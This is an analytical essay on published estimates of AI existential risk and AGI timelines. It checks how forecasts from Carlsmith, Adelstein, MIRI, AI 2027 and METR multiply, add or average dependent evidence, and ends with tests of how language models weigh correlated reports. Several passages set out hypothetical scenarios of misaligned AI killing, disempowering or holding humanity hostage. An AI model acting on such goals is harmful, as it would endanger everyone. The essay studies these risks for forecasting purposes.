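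Eli Lifland, another reviewer, thinks the six premises lead people to ask whether a single AI system will take over, when they should ask whether the world will reach a stable state in which nobody deploys a system that could. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of a disastrous deployment, the risk of at least one disaster is about 65%. But if one technical fact decides all ten cases, the risk is still 10%. Lifland's point is therefore a good reason to raise an estimate only to the extent that the developers can fail independently. Carlsmith agreed that the stable state matters, but worried that estimating the chance of reaching a good future would bring in misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

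Lifland's credences in Carlsmith's six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, so in his estimate routes outside those premises added 5 to 10 percentage points.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected more to the answer than to the method. He thought people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do good, tend to publish the lowest number they can defend. One of his examples was a 2016 forecast that gave a probability of "at least 10%" for transformative AI within 20 years, with no upper figure. He also believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, though another commenter offered to bet against that.

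Carlsmith replied that what he knew of researchers' views was different, and that people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to be more worried than others. He added that rounding a number up to be cautious is also a bias. If Bensinger is right about the habit, it makes published estimates too low, but he doesn't show that it affected any of Carlsmith's six numbers.

### Adelstein's 2.6%

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and gave his own estimate of the risk. He lists five things that could prevent catastrophe.

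| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods are enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

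The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%. Adelstein says that each number is conditional on the other safeguards having failed. He originally put the last number at 30%, which gave a product of 2.3%, and changed it after learning that an advanced model could probably run on a personal computer.

The 2.6% estimate covers only misaligned AI. He gives about an 8% chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way in the near future, so quoting 2.6% as his estimate of all the danger from AI leaves out most of it. The 2.6% estimate also has no deadline, so it shouldn't be compared with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 without an adjustment.

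Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, published a long critique in 2026. His most damaging point is that Adelstein uses the same evidence in both alignment stages. Adelstein first argues that today's methods will be enough, citing steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, training it in many environments, and reading its written reasoning. He then lists all three again among his reasons for thinking that sophisticated methods will work. But the third stage assumes that today's methods have failed, so these reasons should count for much less there.

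A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy and a 40% chance that it is hard. Today's methods and the sophisticated ones each have a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 32.5% chance if it is hard. Each set then works 70% of the time on its own. But if today's methods have failed, alignment is probably hard, and the sophisticated ones fail 61% of the time, not 30%. The total becomes 5.3%. If the sophisticated methods instead fail 70% of the time in that case, the total is 6.0%.

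Adelstein did say that the numbers were conditional, and some of his reasons are new at the third stage, including AI lie detectors, tools for reading a model's internal workings, and getting AI systems to do alignment research. He might think these have a 70% chance of working even after ordinary training has failed. Readers can see that some of his other reasons also appear under the second stage, but only he could say how much of the 70% depends on them. He could check by removing the repeated reasons and estimating the third stage again.

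Harms had criticized Adelstein for relying on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. A commenter argued that Adelstein was using "RLHF" as shorthand for all current methods, and Harms accepted that much of that part of his critique might therefore fail. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because the more methods the second stage includes, the fewer are left for the third.

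Harms also objects to Adelstein's remark about the "outside view", which means judging a case by general experience instead of its details. Adelstein writes that many of the steps are considerably uncertain on this view, so he would still end up near his own number. This is a mistake, because uncertainty about the steps gives a low probability of doom only if one has already chosen to divide doom, rather than survival, into steps. Giving each of five stages 50% produces 3.1%, close to his 2.6%, and the geometric mean of his five numbers is 48%. Soares's worry about coin-flips therefore applies much better to Adelstein than to Carlsmith, although Adelstein gives separate reasons for each number.

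Harms shows that the same habit can produce a high p(doom). Somebody could say that humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, decide that a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable for any one year, and end up with a 63% chance of extinction.

One of Harms's own arguments treats five stages as independent, though they depend heavily on one another. For a near miss to save humanity, he says, the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then recalls Adelstein's remark that five stages at 80% each come to about one in three, which is well below Adelstein's 60%. But people who have banded together against an AI have already noticed it, and a frightening attack makes a lasting ban more likely. Harms may still be right that 60% is too high.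 If 33% is correct and Adelstein's other numbers are left unchanged, the total is 4.3%.

Harms also points to routes to catastrophe that fit the five stages poorly. Most superintelligent systems might be aligned while one hostile system holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. Or people might gradually give up control to keep up with competitors who had already done so. These examples can only raise the combined figure, but it is unclear by how much, because Adelstein's separate 8% may already cover some of this.

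Adelstein's answers, as Harms reports them, are mostly clarifications. For instance, he agreed with Harms's paraphrase of the stages and explained that "nobody builds it" means nobody ever builds it, even in the very distant future. That makes his 10% for the first stage harder to defend, since it also has to cover every later attempt.

Adelstein's review contains another argument for a higher number. The AI researcher Carl Shulman puts the risk at 20%, and Adelstein asks whether he can be 10 to 1 confident that this is unreasonable. If he gave exactly 10 to 1 odds that his own figure was right and Shulman's wrong, he should give Shulman's figure 1/11 of the weight, which would make his estimate 4.2%. Adelstein resists deferring in this way, partly because he thinks it would have served him badly on other existential risks.

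### Estimates close to certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares don't multiply probabilities to reach their conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is also a conditional claim, and they hope governments will stop anyone from building superintelligence. Someone who gave that claim a 99% probability, and gave a 70% probability to somebody building superintelligence with methods like today's, would have a p(doom) of about 69%.

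According to Harms, Yudkowsky avoids giving a figure because his estimates have been unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives without a breakthrough in alignment. Soares has put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, and that this claim has "a disjunctive character" because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, might be enough on its own. Suppose there are five such advantages, each with a 50% chance of being decisive. The chance that at least one is decisive is 97% if they are independent, but 50% if all five depend on a single fact, such as whether fast thinking can replace slow laboratory experiments. Adelstein questions whether it can, suggesting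 that an AI might need more experiments than it could run in secret.

Even if AI did outperform humans, that would be only one part of the argument. Bensinger set out the rest when the philosopher David Chalmers asked about it. He made four claims: powerful AI systems that don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can, such systems won't value it by default, they will soon be capable of killing everyone, and no breakthrough in alignment or international cooperation will come in time. All four have to be true, so the case for near-certainty contains a stage product after all. The conditional probabilities have to average about 97.4% for the total to reach 90%, and about 99.75% for it to reach 99%.

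High probabilities like these can be right, and people tend to avoid them even when they are. But each one needs its own defence. A strong argument that AI will be capable is not evidence that nobody will find a way to align it.

Soares has also listed about sixteen things that have to go right for humanity to survive. For example, a leading organization must have a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, its researchers must foresee every lethal problem, and nobody can leak the technology. Sixteen independent requirements with an 80% chance each would leave a 2.8% chance of survival, but Soares doesn't make that calculation. He says that the requirements are correlated, that success at some could make others unnecessary, and that survival is more likely than the product suggests. The correlation comes mostly from how competent humanity is, and he thinks the response to Covid-19 showed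 that it isn't very competent.

Invented numbers show how much depends on that judgement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will prove competent, and that its chance of meeting each requirement is 98% if it does and 78% if it doesn't. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but humanity's chance of meeting all sixteen is now 8.9%. If the chance of competence is 40%, and the figure for an incompetent humanity falls to 68% to keep the average at 80%, the chance of meeting all sixteen is 29%. Soares doesn't treat the failures as independent, but his conclusion depends on being nearly sure that humanity won't prove competent, and the length of the list adds little to the case for it.

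The remaining support comes from experience. Harms attributes MIRI's pessimism to years of looking hard for solutions and finding none. These failures are correlated, because a fairly small group of people with similar ideas did much of the searching and judged the results. Suppose this group had a 20% chance of finding nothing even if alignment is solvable in time, perhaps because it started too early or looked in the wrong places. All the failures together then have a Bayes factor of at most 5 in favour of alignment being unsolvable in time, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to no more than 83%. One reader of the book similarly complained that many researchers know of no method that would work but are nowhere near 99% sure of disaster.

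Soares allows that his whole model may be wrong, and says that most of his hope comes from surprises he hasn't thought of. As with Yampolskiy's 99.99%, that possibility limits how high his estimate can be. Someone who would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if the argument were flawed can reach 99% overall only if they think the chance of a flaw is 2% or less.

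## Checking published forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Any p(doom) with a deadline depends partly on when dangerous AI will exist. Published forecasts of that date multiply the probabilities of several conditions, add up delays, or average the results of different models. If several inputs share an assumption, a product can be too low, the range of a sum can be too narrow, and agreement between models can look like independent evidence when it comes from a single guess.

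### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

The 0.4% used earlier to illustrate the allowance for a wrong model comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. A superhuman AI that was very expensive to run wouldn't count, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They estimate each probability on the assumption that the conditions above it hold.

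| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| They massively scale up production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
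| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that even 3% seems unlikely, and that getting above 10% requires probabilities that feel unreasonably high. The geometric mean of their ten factors is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the product to reach 10%. That isn't extreme for a factor that assumes several other hard things have already gone well. It may feel extreme because of the reluctance to use high numbers that Yudkowsky described.

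When a reader objected that falling costs and rising chip production are strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that they had already taken this into account in their 46% estimate for chips. They said the estimate would have been "much, much lower" without the earlier conditions. So the two sides disagree only about whether 46% is high enough.

Reversing the order of the two stages would help settle that. Leaving the robots aside, the chance of both low cost and mass production is 16% × 46%, or 7.4%. Suppose the forecasters would have put the chance of mass production at 10% before hearing anything about cost. To be consistent, they would then have to put the chance of low cost given mass production at 74%. If they would instead say 95%, because mass production is most of what makes computing cheap, one of the original numbers is probably too low. If they would say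 40%, one is probably too high.

Critics also doubted that all ten conditions are required. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043*, one commenter called the path "unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter expected AI to be transformative well before it learns as quickly as a person, partly by doing the research that leads to automated physical labour. Dropping the condition about learning raises the overall probability to 1.0%, and also dropping the one about robots raises it to 1.7%.

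Another reader objected to the last five conditions. If the first five are as unlikely as the forecast implies, they will probably be met only just before 2043, which leaves little time for a war or a depression to interfere afterwards. Without the last five probabilities, the product is 1.1%. The objection fails if the first five probabilities were estimated assuming that nothing derails progress, because they would then leave out the risk that, for example, a war in 2030 derails it.

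None of these corrections gets the total above 10%, so a reader who thinks the answer is far too low has to dispute the inputs. Some of those inputs look poor in late 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, estimated that AI already cost about a thirtieth as much as a person on a typical task in one large set of software tasks. Their estimate covers only tasks AI could do at the time, but it makes the 16% probability for low cost hard to defend. Someone who now gives the first three conditions 95%, 90% and 80%, and changes nothing else, gets 7.1%. Also raising robots and chips to 80% each gives 16.5%.

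The fall in cost doesn't mean that every factor is too low. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called for an industry-wide pause, so a 30% chance that regulation delays AGI past 2043 is at least as easy to defend now as in 2023. The same post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows things down. That forecast doesn't require robots and sets derailments aside. Removing the six factors for robots and derailments from the 2023 product still leaves only 1.8%, so very little of the disagreement is about definitions.

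### Adding up the gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast a narrower event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This AI could do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, thirty times as fast, and would be cheap enough for the company to run thirty copies per human engineer. One of their two methods starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross seven further gaps. The table gives median estimates in months, at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates.

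| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

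When a forecast adds up the time needed to close several gaps, each entry must include only the extra time needed once the earlier gaps are closed, just as each probability in a product must be conditional on the earlier steps. Otherwise, the forecast double-counts work that companies do in parallel. Lifland and Jurkovic define each milestone as strictly harder than the one before, and they keep the entry for interacting projects small because it overlaps with two other entries.

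Leaving out a gap makes the date too early. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that forecasters have usually discovered new gaps after AI crossed the old ones. The "anything else" row allows for that. The FutureSearch forecasters made their overall date about another year later to account for things the sum doesn't cover. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* lists government intervention and stumbles by the leading companies among them.

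The sums in the last row aren't the medians of the totals, and how far off they are depends on how correlated the gaps are. Suppose there are two gaps, each with a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 30.

| | Gaps independent | One cause decides both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of 6 months in total | 36% | 60% |
| Chance of 33 months | 48% | 0% |
| Chance of 60 months | 16% | 40% |
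| Mean | 27.6 months | 27.6 months |
| Standard deviation | 18.7 months | 26.5 months |
| Median | 33 months | 6 months |

The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so correlation doesn't change it, although covariance between stages does change the mean of a product. Positive correlation makes both extremes more likely. Here it raises the chance of crossing both gaps within a year from 36% to 60%, and the chance of needing five years from 16% to 40%.

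Correlation between the gaps does change the median total time, which is the figure that newspapers quote. This is because each gap's distribution has a long tail of slow outcomes. Lifland's estimate for the cost and speed gap, for example, has a median of 6.9 months but an 80% range of 1 to 48 months. He uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts the mean at about 22 months. Independent gaps give several separate chances for one to take years, whereas strongly correlated gaps typically all close fairly quickly, so correlation lowers the median.

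Lifland and Jurkovic sample the gaps with a positive correlation in their simulation, reasoning that if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. That is the right choice, but it means readers need the range as well as the median. In the original version, Lifland's median from this method was 2028, with an 80% range from 2025 to beyond 2050.

### titotal's critique

The other method extrapolates the "time horizon" of AI systems. METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, defines this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

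In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized both methods at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting above all to the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the time horizon grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last, and another 45% that it grows "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

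Under the second assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. Lifland's starting point was 15 minutes, and his median guess for the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 10 working years, which is about 16 doublings away.

| Horizon required | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
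| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (the top of Lifland's range) | 104 months | 41 months |

On the superexponential curve, the forecast date hardly depends on how good the AI has to be. Making the required horizon 120 times longer adds only four months. In the nearly half of simulations that use this curve, the wide range for the required horizon therefore adds much less uncertainty about the date than a reader might think.

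Lifland checked the critique for errors before it was published and made several changes to the model. The May 2025 revision had already moved his medians from 2027 to 2029 for the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 for the gaps method. titotal thought the new version was better but that most of the objections still applied. Lifland defended publishing the model, arguing that it was the least bad one available and that people can criticize reasoning only if they can see it. The two still disagreed about how likely superexponential growth is.

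Part of the dispute was about how closely a model has to fit past data. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal asked for too close a fit in several places. That seems fair for the noisy early data points, but it is a weaker defence of the growth curve, because exponential and superexponential curves both fit a few years of data tolerably well and give forecasts three years apart.

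### Evidence that enters a timeline twice

In both *AI 2027* methods, progress also speeds up as AI begins to help with research. The trend they start from may already include some of that help, so the methods may count it twice.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months, and AI assistance already makes progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. Without AI, each doubling would take 6 months. If AI later makes research three times as fast as people alone, the doubling time should fall to 6/3, or 2 months. A modeller who instead divides the observed 4 months by 3 gets 1.3 months, because this counts the existing 1.5-times speedup twice.

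In 2025 this mistake couldn't have mattered much. One of the reasons Lifland and Jurkovic gave for superexponential growth was that the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to about 3.5, and AI assistance might have caused part of that fall. But Jurkovic thought AI was making algorithmic progress at most 30% faster, and that algorithms accounted for half of all progress. Overall progress would then be at most 15% faster, which would only shorten the doubling time from 7 months to about 6.1.

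They made a different mistake with the speed-up. The model was meant to interpolate between a small speed-up at the start and a large one when the superhuman coder arrives. With endpoints of 1.1 and 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but a coding error produced 3.06. They announced the error in December 2025 and said it had shifted the median by about nine months. Many people had already argued about the model, but mostly about its assumptions rather than its arithmetic.

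Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the August version of their successor model, the AI Futures Model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Earlier versions treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI. By 2026 AI's contribution was too large to ignore, and they explain that the old assumption would by now have produced dates that were too early. The new version distinguishes the two paces.

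METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later gave a much higher figure, estimating that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone.

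Anyone using this figure has to decide where it belongs in the model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour means more effective research, and more research produces better AI. The observed doubling of speed has to be divided among these links, so the less of it someone attributes to AI labour, the more they should attribute to other causes of higher research productivity. On a logarithmic scale, attributing 80% of the doubling to AI labour gives it a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. The two multiply to 2. Counting the full factor of 2 for both AI labour and everything else would make the model run at four times the old speed.

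Lifland and colleagues mostly avoid double counting in their November forecasts. Their simplest method extends the recent pace in a straight line, adds no further speed-up, and still has a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that would let a company replace all its human researchers, arriving by the end of 2027. Another method keeps only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, then lets automation continue. Its median arrival date is February 2027. When they also require a factor of 1.2 in May, the median gets later, because many of the discarded runs had been accelerating even faster.

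*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shows how one result can enter a forecast through several inputs. It moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Three of the reasons for the change involve Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It added a data point, it helped persuade him that the doubling time was 4 months rather than 5.5, and its "impressiveness" led him to cut the horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one.

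The first two uses are ordinary curve-fitting. Whether the third is double counting depends on what impressed him about the model. If it was the length of the tasks the model could finish, he was counting the same evidence twice, because the data point already included it. He had learned something new if the model was more useful in real work than its horizon suggested. Cutting the requirement to a third saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so double counting could explain at most around a third of the change.

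### Mixtures of models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of the third kind. Her draft report on "biological anchors" used comparisons with nature to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another was all the computation done by evolution. Others were based on the size of the genome or on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She weighted the anchors, reserved 10% probability for the case that none of them was enough, and got a median arrival date of about 2050.

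The anchors all rely on largely the same forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to turn a quantity of computation into a date. The mixture therefore allows for fewer possibilities than it appears to, even though the anchors differ enormously in how much computation they require. Suppose three equally weighted anchors require 1,000 times, a million times and a billion times today's effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms).

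| Effective computation grows tenfold | First anchor | Second anchor | Third anchor | Chance of arrival within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| every three years | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years | 33% |
| every year | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years | 100% |

If the growth rate is wrong, every anchor's date is wrong in the same direction, and changing the weights on the anchors can't correct the error. Similar dates from two anchors would also be weak evidence that those dates are right. The solution is to assign a probability to each growth rate and average over the growth rates as well as the anchors.

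Cotra has since moved towards earlier dates. By 2022 her median was 2040. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's measurement was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

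The AI Futures Model is also a mixture. Its August version set the capability needed for an automated coder in three ways, from time horizons, from company revenue, and from how much AI speeds up software engineers. The last is the simplest to follow. Kokotajlo thought engineers were working twice as fast with AI, that the excess over 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and so the date is May 2028. (The full model, which lets the growth rate change, gave earlier dates.)

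Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods he calls independent, and became slightly more confident as a result. A slight increase was about right, because although the methods use different data, one person chose the parameters for all three, and all three use the same model of how computation and research will grow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing numbers. By the formula for correlated sources, three methods whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to one and a half independent ones.

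Averaging estimates does not increase confidence when they agree, so Kokotajlo had to add the extra confidence by hand. A mistaken belief that the estimates were independent would make that addition too large.

The November forecasts share more of their evidence. Most of the half-dozen methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but Lifland and colleagues name the METR assessment as the biggest single influence on their views, and several of the methods use Anthropic's own figures about its staff and research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If METR has misread it, most of the methods will be wrong too.

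### How the forecasts have fared

The 18 months of forecasts that Todd scored included his own. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 | past 3 hours in April 2026 |
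| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading "six months" in their forecasts as six to eighteen months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

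He gives two reasons for his misses. First, he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. That input was wrong but reasonable at the time. Second, he failed to see that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so he expected the next step after 10% to end at about 12%. This structural error would have made the forecast wrong even with the right growth rate.

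Because the same two mistakes affected most of his benchmark forecasts, the misses aren't independent evidence that he is biased towards slow progress. They also provide little evidence about forecasts that don't depend on benchmarks. A critic who multiplied the odds of early AGI once for each row of the table would be counting one surprise, that the fast trend continued, five times.

The time-horizon trend has held up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Cotra's January median of 24 hours therefore looks better than she thought in March, although METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks, and the older set might have given a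 higher figure.

It is harder to say whether the trend measures the right thing. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 set and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would shift a forecast date by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

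Extrapolation also assumes that increasing the length of tasks AI can do by a given factor is equally hard at any starting length. Fithian (2026) disputes this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between task length and difficulty was steadier beyond half an hour, so his finding matters most when comparing today's pace with the early years of the trend.

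The largest discrepancy is between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the lag will grow too. METR's measurements could still be correct. The weakness would then be in the assumption that a coder needs a certain horizon on METR's tasks, which both *AI 2027* methods use as an input.

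*AI 2027* itself has so far proved slightly too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. But on the speed-up from AI research, the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, their group now thinks reality is five months ahead. A single grade for the whole forecast hides this difference.

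The speed-up is also the clearest case of an outcome that shows a forecast was off without showing why. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave a speed-up of 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. If there was a 20% chance before the news that the model's structure was wrong, and a better structure would have given the speed-up a 20% chance, the news would raise the probability of a structural fault to 56%. Bad luck or a misread report could still be the explanation. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameters and the equations and reached no firm conclusion.

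Lifland's own adjustments show how quickly the verdict on a forecast can change. In 2025 his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he set his personal median at 2030 because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about. The model did have a bug, and in August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment, since 2030 looked closer to the truth. By November he expected the more demanding superhuman researcher in 2027. If he is right, the buggy model's date of December 2028 will prove more accurate than his adjusted date of 2030.

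## Testing how language models weigh dependent evidence

Someone estimating AI risk can have a large language model (LLM) search for papers, summarize them and suggest a probability. If ten of the papers describe the same experiment, together they should carry little more weight than one paper. In autumn 2026, several research groups tested whether models weigh such evidence correctly.

Language models often read copied material. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet, usually because both outlets used the same news agency or had the same owner. The true share is probably higher, since the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles.

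Systems that pool the work of several AI agents can make a shared source even harder to spot, because each agent passes on a conclusion in its own words. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, warn that three agents using the same documents or the same underlying model may supply much less independent information than their three messages appear to contain. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed still accepted rumours more than half the time when they decided by majority vote. The rate didn't fall below half even when a judge who could see the original material reviewed their conclusions.

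### An exact answer to compare with

We can tell that a model has overcounted its evidence only if we know the right answer. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) therefore invented 2,976 small puzzles, which they call worlds, whose right answers follow from Bayes' theorem.

Each world has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Each of two sources has an opinion about the fact, which may be wrong, and issues three reports of that opinion, any of which may be garbled. Every report, taken alone, is right 65% of the time. The worlds differ in how much of the error comes from wrong opinions and how much from garbling, and so in how strongly the errors in one source's reports are correlated.

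| Correlation between errors | The source is right | A report garbles its source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Probability after them, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3.0 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1.0 | 65% |

In the top row, the source is always right and each report goes wrong independently of the others, so the reports are conditionally independent even though they share a source label. In the bottom row, the second and third reports are copies of the first.

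The row for a correlation of 0.3 shows how the weights arise. Suppose all three of a source's reports say yes. If the true answer is yes, this happens when the source is right and no report is garbled (74.9% × 80.1%³), or when the source is wrong and all three are (25.1% × 19.9%³). That makes 38.7%. If the true answer is no, the same sum gives 13.5%. The Bayes factor of the three reports together is 38.7/13.5, or 2.87, while one report has a Bayes factor of 65/35, or 1.86. Since log 2.87 is 1.70 times log 1.86, the three are worth 1.70 reports. (The formula for equally correlated sources would give 1.88, a little too much for yes-or-no reports.)

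Shao and colleagues gave the models all the numbers they needed, including the correlation, and labelled every report with its source. The models therefore had to weigh the evidence correctly but didn't have to discover that it was dependent.

### When counting each source once does harm

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this with a rule in the prompt that told the model to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as right 65% of the time. They compared each model's answers with and without the rule. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the model's answer and the exact probability, across the 744 worlds where the reports' errors were independent.

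| Model | Error without the rule | Answers that matched the rule | Error with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 744 of 744 | 0.044 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 744 of 744 | 0.044 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 727 of 744 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 165 of 744 | 0.065 |

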